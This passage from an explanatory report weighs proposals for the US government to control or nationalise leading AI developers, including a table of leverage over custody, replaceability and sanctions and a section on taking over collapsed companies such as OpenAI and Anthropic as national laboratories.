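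| Custody | A large gain over the weights, but many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. |
| Replaceability | Worse if the government merged the companies, because it would have no one else to turn to. |
| Usable sanctions | The government could dismiss managers, but fines would cost it money and researchers could still resign. |

### Taking over a company that has failed

Some of the 2026 proposals had little to do with weapons. Senator Sanders wanted the public to own half the shares of successful AI companies. The security expert Schneier argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if the two companies collapsed, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. He wrote when AI shares were falling and people doubted that the leading developers would ever make a lasting profit.

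A takeover after a collapse would avoid some of the problems that jhallard describes. The shares would be cheap, investors would already have lost their money, and researchers might welcome a secure employer. But the best researchers might have left by then, as they could if a coerced company declined.

Calling nationalised AI companies a national laboratory would not determine who controlled them, since contractors run most of America's existing national laboratories. The government would also have to cover each year the chip and electricity costs that customers had not been willing to pay.
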